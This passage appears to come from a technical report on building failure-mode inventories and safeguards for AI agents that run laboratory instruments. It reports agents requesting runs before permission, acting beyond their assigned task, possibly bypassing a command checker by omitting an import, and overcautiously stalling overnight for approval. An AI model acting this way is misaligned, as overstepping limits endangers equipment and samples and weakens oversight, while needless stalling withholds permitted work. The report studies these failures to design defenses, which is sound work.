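| Overall score on the semi-open test | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| Unsafe factors found (recall) | 84.8 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| Named factors that were correct (precision) | 89.6 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 42.9 |
| Moderate- and high-risk tasks rated correctly | 94.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 | 72.1 |

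Across all the models, scores were an average of 32% lower on the semi-open test than on the multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice question can make a hazard easier to spot by listing it among the answers, but an agent working in a laboratory isn't given such a list.

GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors, but most of the factors it named were not on the experts' list. An inventory therefore needs separate entries for missed hazards and false alarms. False alarms can make missed hazards more dangerous if staff get used to dismissing the agent's warnings.

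The errors in risk level are more worrying. GPT-5.2 misrated about a third of the moderate- and high-risk tasks, apparently as safer than they were. Under the benchmark's rules, the robot could then continue when it should stop.

LABSHIELD measures answers about pictures, and no robot carried out the plans. GPT-5.2 also helped generate the tasks, which might have given it an advantage. The results date from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

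According to Sun and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, LabSafety Bench (the test that Safe-SDL cites) has 3,128 items on laboratory safety and uses images as well as text, but it doesn't show scenes from a robot's viewpoint or test whether a model refuses unsafe instructions. A good result would show that a model knows about hazards, but not that it would spot one through a wrist camera and stop. Sun and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for when a model can recite the rules but still fails to apply them in a cluttered room.

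### What the agent may decide

Even an agent that calculates correctly and recognises hazards may do something nobody has allowed. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this on an LC–MS instrument, which separates the chemicals in a sample and measures the mass of their molecules. The experiment compared six oxidant systems for making an azo dye. It used 28 wells, with four for each system at different amounts of oxidant and four as controls.

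The agent proposed the experiment, and chemists reviewed the design and prepared the plate by hand. A researcher then approved the objective, the way of scoring the results, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the permitted wells. A separate switch allowed the agent to act. Within these limits, the agent could choose which well to measure next, repeat a measurement, reject bad data, interpret the results and rank the oxidants. It could not approve its own campaign or change the method.

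The agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had turned on the switch. The software rejected the request, and the agent posted it in the project's chat room for the researcher to review. Later, the agent worked for nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

The agent flagged two wells, B2 and C4, as possible failed transfers, in which the sample had not reached the plate properly. It also flagged a poor measurement of a third well, F2. Chemists confirmed the failed transfers. The agent correctly identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, and a separate analysis of the data gave the same result.

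The agent drafts the campaign's objective, so an error in the objective could begin in the model. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all the starting material but made little dye. If the researcher had approved a campaign to maximise consumption of the starting material, the agent could have obeyed every limit and still chosen a poor oxidant.

The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough without the later increase. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign and did not count towards either limit. An inventory entry for "too many injections" therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to one campaign or to the whole instrument.

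The injection limit may also affect how the agent chooses wells. Liu and colleagues later repeated the campaign with a simulated instrument that returned the original data. With limits below 28, the agent typically found the best well at about its seventh injection. In the one trial that allowed 28 injections, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at injection 21. One trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that a laboratory should retest the agent after changing a limit.

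Nobody tested the emergency stop during the physical campaign. It blocks new requests but lets an injection already under way finish, which is reasonable for a seven-minute measurement. The same design on a hot plate would leave the heater on.

### Entries for the inventory

In 2026 tests, agents sometimes acted beyond their assigned task. For an LC–MS station, the inventory might list the failure mode as "agent removes another user's run from the queue to make room for its own". The likely cause is a broad objective combined with permissions the task doesn't require, and the effect is a lost measurement or a spoiled sample. As a safeguard, the laboratory could give the agent access only to its own runs and enforce this limit on the instrument's computer, outside the model. Staff could test the safeguard by filling the queue and asking the agent for an urgent measurement. They would revise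 the entry after a new model, tool or permission, or after any refused request outside the task.

The table lists this failure mode with others from the studies above. It leaves out the scores, which each laboratory would have to work out for its own equipment.

| Failure mode | Finding | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a diluted stock as the pure chemical | Models without reasoning did this in the electrolyte test (Panapitiya and colleagues) | Fixed code recalculates the concentration in each vial |
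| Gives a calculation tool the wrong value or unit | Mixed teams did this in the synthesis tests (Panapitiya and colleagues) | Tool requires units and checks the total against the vial's capacity |
| Leaves out the cooling step | One imine procedure left the plate at 60 °C (Panapitiya and colleagues) | Harness rejects a heating step that has no end |
| Self-check adds unnecessary steps | The mixed team with guided checks added extra water steps (Panapitiya and colleagues) | A person sees every change the check makes |
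| Calculates the wrong result from a measurement | Agents met only 28–46% of analysis criteria (Cai and colleagues) | Fixed script repeats the analysis |
| Rates a hazard too low | GPT-5.2 misjudged about a third of the riskier tasks (Sun and colleagues) | Interlock that doesn't depend on the model's rating |
| Requests a run before it has permission | Software refused one such injection (Liu and colleagues) | Permission switch outside the model |
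| Acts beyond its assigned task | Some agents did this in tests in 2026 | Access only to the runs and instruments the task needs |

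## Turning past mistakes into enforceable rules at the Hein Lab

Most of the safeguards in the table above are limits, permissions or rules in the software around the model. A laboratory's own breakages are a good starting point for writing such rules. The Hein Lab, which automates organic chemistry at the University of British Columbia, worked on this with computer scientists at the same university. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting program, which checks each command before it reaches an instrument.

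The commands came from Python scripts written by people, including students with no experience of controlling hardware. One device, which doses powder into vials, has a software-controlled glass door. The door had broken more than once because a programmer forgot the line of code that opens it. If a programmer forgot the line that collects the finished vial, the next vial would hit the one still inside.

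The laboratory already had some protection. Its hot plate has a built-in temperature limit, and programmers added checks to their own scripts, such as a maximum dose of 10 mg. But a built-in limit covers only one device, so an arm whose limit stops it from hitting the floor may still hit another arm. Script checks could cover several devices, but only if each programmer remembered to add them.

### Where the rules came from

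The first source was a log of 128,785 commands of 52 types, which Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues (2022) recorded at the Hein Lab over three months and described in *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset*. They wanted to detect network intruders, but the log also contained patterns that suggested safety rules. A device's door had to open before an arm entered, which should hold in any laboratory, while the practice of adding solids to containers before liquids seemed specific to the Hein Lab.

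Only some of the habits recorded in a laboratory's log have to do with safety. In the Hein Lab's solubility experiments, for example, the robot adds solvent to a solid until the solid dissolves, so the solid goes in first. Another laboratory might safely add the solvent first.

How often a command appears is also a poor guide to its importance. Fewer than 2% of the logged commands went to the dosing device. Yet three of the 25 runs that Gujarati and colleagues supervised ended in a crash, and two of those crashes involved the device's front door.

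The second source was the laboratory's researchers, whose top priorities were keeping the arms from hitting equipment or people and keeping the hot plate below its limit. When their criteria conflicted with a pattern in the log, Wattoo and colleagues used the researchers' criteria. They give no example of this, but the choice makes sense because a log doesn't record why people did something. Researchers can also forget things, as the hospital FMEA teams did when they left omitted doses off their lists. The third source, the checks in existing scripts, can help catch what researchers forget because somebody had already thought each check worth writing down.

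Gujarati and colleagues had also tried to find bad runs without rules. Their program learned which commands usually follow one another and scored each run by how unusual its sequence was. The best version flagged all three crashes but also four of the 22 harmless runs. This method would probably work even less well for an agent, because an agent that designs new experiments will often produce unusual but safe sequences.

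### The rulebase

RABIT sorts equipment into four types:

- A container holds a substance and usually has a stopper.
- A robot arm moves around and can pick up, carry and place objects.
- A dosing system adds a substance to a container.
- An action device is either active or inactive, like a heater, shaker or centrifuge.

Each type has state variables, such as whether a door is open or a gripper is holding something, and actions that change them. A precondition must hold before an action starts, and a postcondition must hold after it finishes. For example, the gripper must be empty before it picks up a vial and must be holding it afterwards.

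The rulebase has 11 general rules and four for the Hein Lab alone, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| Doors (4 general rules) | An arm may not enter a device through a closed door. A door may not close on an arm. A device with a door may start only with the door closed, and the door must stay closed while it runs. |
| Arms (2) | An arm may move only to an unoccupied location, and may pick something up only with an empty gripper. |
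| Containers (4) | An action device may run only with a container inside it, and the container may not be empty. Transfers need both stoppers off, a supply in the first container and room in the second. |
| Limits (1) | Settings such as temperature and stirring speed must stay within the device's threshold. |
| Hein Lab only (4) | Liquid may go only into a container that already holds solid. A container may enter the centrifuge only if it holds both solid and liquid, it has a stopper, and the red dot on the centrifuge faces north. |

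These rules deal almost entirely with mechanics. None of them prevents two incompatible chemicals from mixing. The temperature rule, like the hot-plate check at the start of the report, covers the plate's limit but not the solvent's boiling point.

The first Hein Lab rule would also block an agent from mixing two liquids in an empty vial, which may be a good experiment. A laboratory that takes rules from its past work should therefore record the reason for each one, so that people can later tell safety rules from habits.

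### One command through the checks

Suppose a script leaves out the line that opens the dosing device's door and then sends the arm inside.

1. When RABIT starts, it collects the status of every device. The dosing device reports that its door is closed.
2. The script issues the move, and tracing software intercepts it on the way to the arm. This is the same software that recorded the original log.
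3. RABIT looks up the precondition for entering a device, `deviceDoorStatus = 1`, which means that the door must be open. The stored value is 0.
4. RABIT raises the alert "Invalid Command!" and the script halts. The arm never receives the command.

If the door is open, RABIT then checks the arm's path for collisions, using a simulator if one is available. Without one, it checks only whether the destination is free. It then predicts the state after the move, allows the command to run, and compares the predicted state with what the devices report.

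This comparison can catch broken equipment as well as bad scripts. If the script tells the door to open but the door jams, RABIT receives a 0 instead of the expected 1 and stops with the alert "Device malfunction!" before the arm moves. But if the device reports the requested position instead of the actual one, RABIT will miss the jam and the arm will hit the glass. The hot plate that returned its target as a readback had the same problem.

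### Sixteen bugs

Testing a safety check requires issuing unsafe commands, which may break expensive equipment if the check fails in a real laboratory. Wattoo and colleagues therefore tested RABIT in three stages. They started in the manufacturer's simulator for the laboratory's arm, where they represented the other devices as simple boxes. They then used a testbed with two cheaper arms, ViperX and Ned2, and cardboard or toy versions of the equipment. Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a page from the university's computer systems group, lists three practice routines for this testbed, including one in which both arms move at once in separate workspaces. Finally, they tested RABIT in the real laboratory.

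The team first broke every rule on purpose, in the simulator or on the testbed, and RABIT detected every violation. This is good evidence that the code implements the rules, but it can't show whether the rules cover the mistakes people actually make.

The team asked a collaborator to act like an inexperienced programmer and introduce bugs into working scripts. The collaborator could change, delete or reorder commands but couldn't touch the equipment. The 16 changes led to four kinds of unsafe behaviour.

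| Kind of bug | Example | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Door | Arm enters the dosing device with the door closed | Detected every time |
| Two arms | Ned2 moves to the vial grid while ViperX is there | Missed; the arms collided |
| Missing vial | Script leaves out the command to pick up the vial | Missed; the experiment continued without it |
| Wrong coordinates | Script sets the pickup height too low | Detected with an empty gripper, missed with a vial in it |

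RABIT initially detected eight of the 16 bugs. The team's revised version detected 12, or 13 with the simulator also running. Even without the simulator, it caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment, and two of the four it missed would only have wasted chemicals.

The later figures probably overstate RABIT's performance because the team revised it and then retested it on the same bugs. The original eight out of 16 is a better guide to how it would handle new mistakes. With so few bugs, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 25% to 75%, and even this assumes that one collaborator's bugs are typical. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their detection rate as an estimate for everyday use.

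Some of the misses were easy to fix. RABIT had calculated collisions for the arm alone, so it missed those involving the vial hanging below the gripper. It detected them after the team added the dimensions of the held object.

The missing vial was harder to catch. In principle, RABIT should have stopped the script at the next placement, because the gripper must be full before the arm can place an object, but the arm had no pressure sensor or camera to show whether it was holding anything. Gujarati and colleagues had found that the current in one arm's joints changes with the weight it carries, so measuring the current might be another way to check. Their lightest test load was 20 g, though, and a small vial may be too light to detect.

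Another bug sent ViperX to a point it could not reach. The arm ignored the command without reporting an error and was ready to continue to the next point. If the programmer had chosen the skipped point to steer around an obstacle, the arm would take the direct route and hit the obstacle. Ned2 halts with an error in the same situation, so code that is safe on Ned2 can be dangerous on ViperX. The simulator caught this bug by checking the whole path.

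### Two arms and a 3 cm error

To predict a collision between two arms, RABIT needs both positions in the same coordinate system. ViperX and Ned2 come from different manufacturers and use different systems. When the team converted both to a shared one, the calculated positions were off by an average of 3 cm, more than the width of many vials. A safety margin large enough to cover that error would rule out many ordinary movements on a crowded bench.

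The team gave up on shared coordinates and kept the arms apart instead. In one version, only one arm may move at a time, while the other stays folded in a known position and RABIT treats it as a fixed box. In the other, a virtual wall divides the workspace, so both arms can move but neither can cross. Both versions prevent the collision without predicting it. The drawback is that the arms must take turns in the first version and can't share equipment in the middle in the second.

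Without the simulator, the checks add about 0.03 seconds per command, or 1.5%. With it, they add about 2 seconds, which more than doubles the time per command. Most of that delay comes from running the simulator's graphical interface, which the team planned to bypass. On a run as long as AutoDNA's, an extra 2 seconds per step would add about five hours, or 3%. That seems a reasonable delay for catching a collision, although it would be more of a nuisance to a student testing a short script.

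RABIT raised no false alarms in these tests. The Berlinguette Lab, another automated laboratory at the university, had stopped using its safety sensors partly over concern about frequent false alarms. Wattoo and colleagues visited that lab and concluded that most of its devices would fit their four types, but they did not run RABIT there.

### When a stop leaves a new hazard

RABIT stops the experiment as soon as a check fails, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous, because somebody may bump into the arm if it stops while holding a volatile substance. The stop also blocks only later commands, so, like the emergency stop on the LC–MS instrument, it could leave a heater on unless the script includes a clean-up routine.

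They suggest moving to a safe state in such cases but do not design one. The right response probably depends on which alert caused the stop. After "Invalid Command!", RABIT has blocked the bad move and its record of the equipment should still be accurate, so the arm could return the vial to the rack. After "Device malfunction!", the record no longer matches the equipment, and moving the arm again could cause a collision of the kind RABIT is meant to prevent. It may then be safer to turn off the heat, keep the arm still and call someone.

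An inventory should therefore list the stop as a step with its own failure modes. For example, a correct alert can cause the failure "Arm stops while holding an open vial of ether."

### A correct rule with a wrong configuration

RABIT gets its information about the laboratory from configuration files. For each device, a researcher enters the type, the position, any door, and the commands that operate it. In the bug tests, the team made sure that these files contained no deliberate errors, so the detection counts don't include configuration errors.

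In a small trial at the Hein Lab, one researcher had half an hour of training and then spent about three hours describing the equipment. The team needed around four more hours to debug the entries. The researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus in one location, and a few syntax errors had caused RABIT to misread other details.

A wrong sign in the configuration file could make RABIT record the dosing device on the opposite side of the bench. The rule that an arm may move only to an unoccupied location would still be correct, but RABIT would treat the device's real position as empty and let the arm hit it. In fault-tree terms, the configuration file is a common cause, since one bad entry can disable every rule that depends on it.

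Wattoo and colleagues suggest a better editor and a stricter file format. These would catch syntax errors and impossible values, but not a plausible position that is 5 cm out. Staff could check for that by moving the empty arm slowly to a point just short of each device and comparing its position with the one in the file.

Once the files were correct, RABIT caught every unsafe action the researcher tried, including an attempt to put more solid into a vial than it could hold. The researcher said they could not have set up RABIT alone but thought it would be particularly useful for training newcomers.

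Some problems can't go into the files. RABIT represents every device as a box, although a centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere. It also has no information about where people are, although the Hein Lab's researchers had named collisions with people as one of their main concerns. A rulebase can hold only what the software can check, so an inventory can keep "arm hits a person" as an open entry, with no automatic safeguard, until somebody installs a suitable sensor.

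### Rules for scripts that agents write

RABIT guarded scripts written by people, and an agent could get around it in ways that a student probably wouldn't. The tracing software replaces parts of the Python libraries that control the devices, and a script normally activates it with a single import line. An agent that writes its own scripts could leave that line out, and its commands would go straight to the instruments. Gujarati and colleagues also built a version in which a separate computer sends all the commands, which adds an average of about 2 milliseconds to each. That version is a better choice for an agent, provided the agent can't change the software on the separate computer.

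More recent systems restrict what the agent can write. *PUDA* (2026) describes software that connects agents to laboratory hardware. During an experiment, the agent chooses named commands and fills in their settings, but it can't rewrite the code that controls a device, which people review beforehand. The device's limits still have to come from the driver, interlocks or human review, so a reviewed command with a bad temperature setting remains a risk. Liu and colleagues repeat some checks outside the agent's process, in the service that controls their LC–MS instrument.

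The systems also differ in what happens after a refusal. RABIT halts the script and a person fixes it. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent whose every action must pass three checks: the call must be well formed, fit the current stage of the experiment, and be physically possible. The second check stops the arm from taking a pH meter while it is holding a test tube, much like RABIT's rule about empty grippers. The agent then receives a log of the violation and makes a new plan. In *La Agente Óptima*, the refusal also explains what would make the request valid. Such feedback saves a lot of human time, but the agent will then design its next attempt to pass the check.

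Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe a case where such an attempt went wrong. Their system at Google, VERID, keeps a digital twin of a liquid-handling robot and runs every block of agent-written commands on a copy of the twin before the real robot moves. VERID draws partly on the operating limits in *Safe-SDL*. The agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together, but the simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent immediately revised its plan to use seven tips for mixing.

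The new plan was physically possible and passed, but mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips used for it. The film then washed into the samples and added about 41% to the intended dose. Only the eighth tip, which was left out of the mixing, delivered the right amount, but it looked faulty because its readings were 28–47% lower than the others. The agent found the cause when it repeated the mixing with a different tip left out and the low reading moved to that tip.

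The simulation tracked volumes and distances correctly but did not model liquid clinging to plastic. No RABIT rule would have caught this either. A laboratory could now add the failure to its inventory, with a rule requiring all tips to have the same history before a comparison. The experiments used only dye and water, and the case studies describe individual rejections without giving a detection rate like RABIT's. It is therefore hard to say how well VERID would stop a dangerous command.

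Systems also differ in how much they rely on their own records after a fault. When communication failed during the same experiment, VERID resumed from its stored state and avoided repeating the work on three dyes. If the software in *La Agente Óptima* dies during a campaign, it instead puts the robot into an error state when it restarts. Resuming saves time and reagents, but it is risky if a technician has moved something in the meantime, like the forgotten reactor in the FMEA table.

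### Rules from safety manuals

The Hein Lab's rules took a lot of discussion and manual work. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this work by training a language model to turn written safety rules into checks that a robot's controller can run. They started with 203 rules from sources such as safety manuals and chemical hazard statements. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, the model has to identify the two substances, the relevant actions (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to test and the response (blocking the action). This fills a gap in RABIT's rulebase, which has no rules about chemical compatibility.

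The main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% with checks the model produced before training to 23.8% with checks it produced afterward. Because both figures come from robots with checks, the difference doesn't measure the effect of adding checks to an unprotected robot. A simple pattern-matching program had a rate of 34.2%, lower than the untrained model's.

In a second, more informative test, Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe scenarios and compared the trained model's checks with checks based on correct, human-approved translations. The correct translations caught 54 scenarios and the trained model's caught 41. The 16 scenarios that the correct translations missed needed kinds of check that the software did not have, such as one that tracks the heat from a reaction. A better translator could therefore catch at most 13 of the 29 scenarios that the trained model missed, because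 an engineer would first have to build the checks for the other 16.

This was all done in simulation, and the robot ran on a controller trained to imitate demonstrations, not on a language model that writes scripts. The checks also relied on the simulator's accurate record of what each container held, which a real laboratory may not have.

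## What fault tests and live trials caught and missed

In real laboratories, plates go missing, cameras disconnect and liquids foam. A laboratory can find out how well its safeguards handle such faults by causing them on purpose (fault injection) or by letting an agent work and recording what goes wrong. Several groups have recently done one or the other, most of them through the same new interface between agents and instruments.

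### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for drivers that let an agent operate equipment. An MHS driver has simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or write one, such as a setpoint. The user describes the device in plain language, including facts that its code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns this description into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. For long or fast jobs, the agent can combine commands into a script that runs without the agent.

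The limits apply whatever the agent decides. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay that compares several accounts of MHS, cites a neuroscientist whose driver caps the laser power on her microscope so that an agent can't bleach a sample by accident. But if the user enters the wrong maximum, the agent and the driver may both rely on it, much as one bad configuration entry could disable several of RABIT's rules. The essay also points out that a "read" command can do harm, since taking a fluorescence reading, for example, exposes the sample to light.

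Anthropic plans to publish the standard after the preview. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review by the Italian technology company noze, reports that at the end of August there was no public specification and no test suite for checking a driver against it. The evidence so far comes from Anthropic and partners with early access, and the review found no independent security evaluation.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

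At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used MHS to run a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras. Mint's *Anthropic's new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* names two of the researchers, Jose Lugo-Martinez and Sina Barazandeh. Before the experiment, the team created six fault conditions:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
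- a device that the system could not reach
- an active emergency stop

The system reportedly blocked all six faults before any device moved. This is encouraging because moving blindly in several of these cases could have broken equipment. The results don't establish a failure rate, though, because the six faults are different and the reports describe only one test of each. Detecting a missing plate may depend on a camera, while detecting a busy reader may depend on a status message, so the reliability of one check doesn't establish the reliability of the other.

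Even six successes with the same fault would prove little. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six trials without a failure, the bound is about 39%, so a safeguard that fails more than a third of the time could still pass all six. Each Carnegie Mellon fault was tested only once, and the bound for a single trial is 95%. To show that each block fails less than 5% of the time, the team would need 59 successful trials per fault, or 354 in total. At two minutes a trial, this would take about 12 hours with empty plates.

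Faults also vary in size and kind. A plate turned by 90° usually won't fit its holder, while a plate turned by 180° fits and puts the samples in reverse order, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. MathWorks' *Conduct Fault Sensitivity Study on Warehouse Robot* demonstrates a more systematic approach in simulation. An engineer injects faults with different properties, finds which ones trigger the robot's emergency brake, and checks the results against an FMEA spreadsheet. A laboratory could do the same with a plate turned or shifted by different amounts.

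All six faults at Carnegie Mellon were present before the arm moved, but somebody may also press the stop button during a movement. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, in the instructions for one of its plate-handling robots, warns that the arm's momentum may then carry it further. "Movement starts during an emergency stop" and "arm keeps moving after an emergency stop" therefore need separate inventory entries and tests.

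Another entry came from the experiment itself, in which the agent measured how the signal from a dye, used in place of a drug, changed with concentration. The strongest samples saturated the reader, so the curve fitted badly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 µg/mL and ran a fresh plate, which gave a good curve. It did this without human intervention, as the team had designed the workflow to allow.

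An expert would probably have made the same choice. But according to the blog essay, the published account doesn't describe how the team set the limits of the agent's discretion. The essay distinguishes between judging a result, using another plate and changing the experiment. The agent's discretion hardly matters with a cheap dye, but an agent handling the last 50 µL of a patient's sample could respect every device limit and still do irreversible damage.

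### Bubbles at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a common test for the amount of protein in a sample. Claude, Anthropic's language model, settled on pipetting speeds of about 140 µL per second for water and 10 µL per second for the thicker protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts considered both reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or misjudged the liquid level.

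Claude handled bubbles badly. Bubbles change the volume that a pipette draws up, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical reading. When the instrument reported an error caused by bubbles, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Genentech's researchers had to explain that the fault was physical and that the robot should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of its reusable skills for handling liquids.

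The instrument detected the problem, so an FMEA team could reasonably have given bubbles a low detection score. But the agent then misunderstood the error and retried when it shouldn't have. An ordinary FMEA has no score for misunderstanding a detected error, so the mistaken retry needs its own row.

A team that read instrument manuals while building its inventory would at least have had a row for bubbles. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* advise against mixing in a well that the robot will use several times, because the mixing volume may exceed the liquid left in the well and introduce bubbles. Genentech's failure had a slightly different cause. The same guidelines also recommend more mixing for thick liquids, the opposite of Genentech's remedy, so a saved skill that always mixes thick liquids less could leave some samples poorly mixed. The skill should apply only after a bubble error,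 and somebody should test it on other liquids.

An agent may diagnose physical faults better if it can see them. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, describes a demonstration in which a robot arm could not find a tube rack. Claude used camera images to confirm that the rack was missing, and the system found it in the centrifuge. The arm then moved the rack to the scanner and continued the run. Automata says misplaced labware accounts for about 80% of its robot-arm errors. Like the 1.5% in the virtual-instrument benchmark, this is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how often the arm or the recovery fails.

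The recovery could also fail in a new way. If the rack was in the centrifuge because its tubes still had to spin, moving it to the scanner would clear the error but send unprepared samples to the next step.

### A laser that recovers by itself

QuEra Computing builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. One of these lasers has to stay at an exact frequency, but a bump or a change in temperature can knock it off. It may then settle at a neighbouring frequency and appear to be locked correctly. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the engineers' recovery script worked about 58% of the time and could handle only the failures they had thought to list.

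QuEra gave Claude the same problem on a test version of the laser system. In each of hundreds of rounds, Claude proposed a change to the script, ran it on the laser and read the log. The finished script is an ordinary program that people can inspect. It reads the instruments, works out what kind of disturbance has occurred and chooses a recovery. It reports success only if one signal shows a lock and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength, which protects against misleading readbacks like those the hot plate could return.

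QuEra then tested the script with no agent involved. Engineers disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, and gave the script no information about the cause. The script restored the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%) and correctly reported failure in the other five.

QuEra traces all five failures in the 700 trials to a single condition of the test equipment, so the trials weren't independent. Independent trials with the same result would give an upper bound of about 1.5% for the failure rate, but a laboratory where that condition is common would see more failures. Its inventory needs a row for the condition itself.

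The trials also provide limited evidence about false reports of success. The script never reported a wrong lock as a right one in 700 trials, but only five trials ended without a lock. Five correct reports leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of failed recoveries that the script would report as successes. The script may also have rejected wrong frequencies before a successful recovery, which would be further evidence that the check works.

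According to noze, the 700 trials used the same set of disturbances as the development runs, so the result may overstate the script's reliability, as with RABIT's second round of bug tests. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot and recovered automatically each time. These events are closer to normal use, and they put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 7%. However, QuEra (2026) credits the agent with the recoveries during the pilot in a press release, so some of them may have happened before the script was finished.

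The 99.3% figure belongs in the script's inventory row. The agent, Claude, needs separate rows because it had problems that the script's test could not reveal. It could not diagnose the fault when the physical hardware failed, and QuEra's laser specialist had to stop it more than once from pursuing something that looked right but wasn't.

In a second project at QuEra, Claude stayed in the control loop, adjusting 12 linked settings to reduce the laser's noise. The software reversed any change that lost the lock. A separate instrument, which Claude could not influence, then compared Claude's settings with a specialist's. The two performed equally well across most of the range, but the specialist's settings had left a disturbance near 220 kHz that the usual instruments don't show. This trial exposed a human failure mode, "specialist misses noise outside the range on the display", which would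 belong in the inventory even if QuEra stopped using agents.

### An agent that waits all night

At QuEra, Claude often stopped to ask for approval before an action that it rated as even slightly risky. If this happened in the evening, the experiment could sit idle until morning. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that takes too many risks, and that preference is easy to defend on a test laser, where a pause only delays the work.

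In other experiments, waiting can do harm. If an agent stops to ask whether it may take a vial off a hot plate, the vial stays at 60 °C until someone answers. Excessive caution is like the cutout that switches off a working hot plate, so it deserves its own entry, with a severity score based on what the equipment does during the wait.

A laboratory could reduce the delays by approving a procedure and a materials budget in advance, as the blog essay suggests, so that the agent has to ask only about significant departures. This would also help the person approving requests, who may start to approve them without reading if 50 routine questions arrive each day. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA and asks a researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher says to stop, the agent cools the samples to 4 °C. A laboratory that copies this arrangement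 also has to decide what happens if the researcher doesn't answer.

The table lists the findings from the MHS pilots as inventory entries. The causes and safeguards are partly suggestions, and each laboratory would have to add its own scores.

| Failure mode | Likely cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves towards a missing or rotated plate | Loading error and a failed camera check | Collision, or samples in the wrong order | Check before each move; repeated tests with different positions |
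| Agent retries in a well with bubbles | Agent treats a physical fault as a bad setting | More bubbles and a false protein reading | After a bubble error, harness allows only a clean well |
| Agent changes the concentration range and uses another plate | Permission to repeat a run has no limit | Scarce sample runs out; results are no longer comparable | Budget for plates and samples; approval for changes to the design |
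| Recovery script cannot restore the laser | Equipment condition outside the script's control | Laser stays offline | Separate wavelength check and an alert to staff |
| Agent keeps changing settings while a part is broken | Agent lacks information about the hardware | Lost time, possibly more damage | Limit on attempts, then a physical inspection |
| Agent waits all night for approval | No actions approved in advance; nobody on call | Lost night or spoiled sample | Approved list of routine actions; safe state after a set time |

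Evidence for such entries should come from run logs where possible, because summaries of the pilots disagree. Anthropic says the old recovery script in the QuEra project took several months to write, while QuEra says two to three weeks. The blog essay describes a more important difference in a project at Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner. Anthropic says that after a camera detected bubbles in a tube, an agent found a centrifuge and sent it commands. Tetsuwan adds that a person carried the samples to the centrifuge and back. An inventory based on Anthropic's account alone would have no row for that person arriving late or dropping the samples.

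### Robots that check for hazards at Liverpool

The MHS pilots mostly concerned faults in an experiment. A University of Liverpool group that uses mobile robots in its chemistry laboratory has built two systems that check for hazards around the equipment.

In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a robot with cameras and gas sensors. As it drives, an image classifier checks the 0.7 m of floor in front of it for spills, dropped vials and other hazards, while a sensor measures vapours. If either detects a problem, the robot stops. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and describe them in words, then classifies the hazard. If the model's label counts as safe, the robot continues. Otherwise, it sends a picture and the readings to a chemist and waits.

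Before the arm picks something up, the system takes a vapour reading and one picture of the station. If the picture looks suspicious, the system takes a second vapour reading and runs a closer classification. This can catch a badly capped vial that would otherwise disrupt every later step.

The second stage reduces false alarms but can only increase missed hazards. Suppose the first stage misses 5% of real hazards and the second wrongly dismisses 4% of those the first stage catches. The system then misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8%, of real hazards. If each stage wrongly flags 10% of the harmless scenes that reach it, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%.

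Vapour is a particular problem while the robot is driving. The gas sensor may detect a leak that is invisible to the camera, but in the published procedure the robot continues or stops based on the vision-language model's label. If the camera image shows a clean floor, the robot could therefore keep driving despite a correct gas alarm.

Veeramani and colleagues tested PREVENT on simulated hazards in a real workflow that prepares powders for X-ray analysis, and they report no missed hazards and no false alarms. Under the zero-failure bound, no misses in 20 tests, for example, would still allow a miss rate of up to 14%. The developers also chose the hazards themselves.

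### What Chemist Eye's 88% and 95% measure

The other system, *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), monitors the room with ordinary and depth cameras, and with infrared cameras at places such as hot plates. A vision-language model checks whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone is lying or crouching on the floor. The infrared cameras raise a fire alarm if the temperature at a chosen spot passes a threshold. The threshold was 55 °C in the tests, so the 60 °C vial from the start of the report would have set off the alarm, but a laboratory can set the threshold higher.

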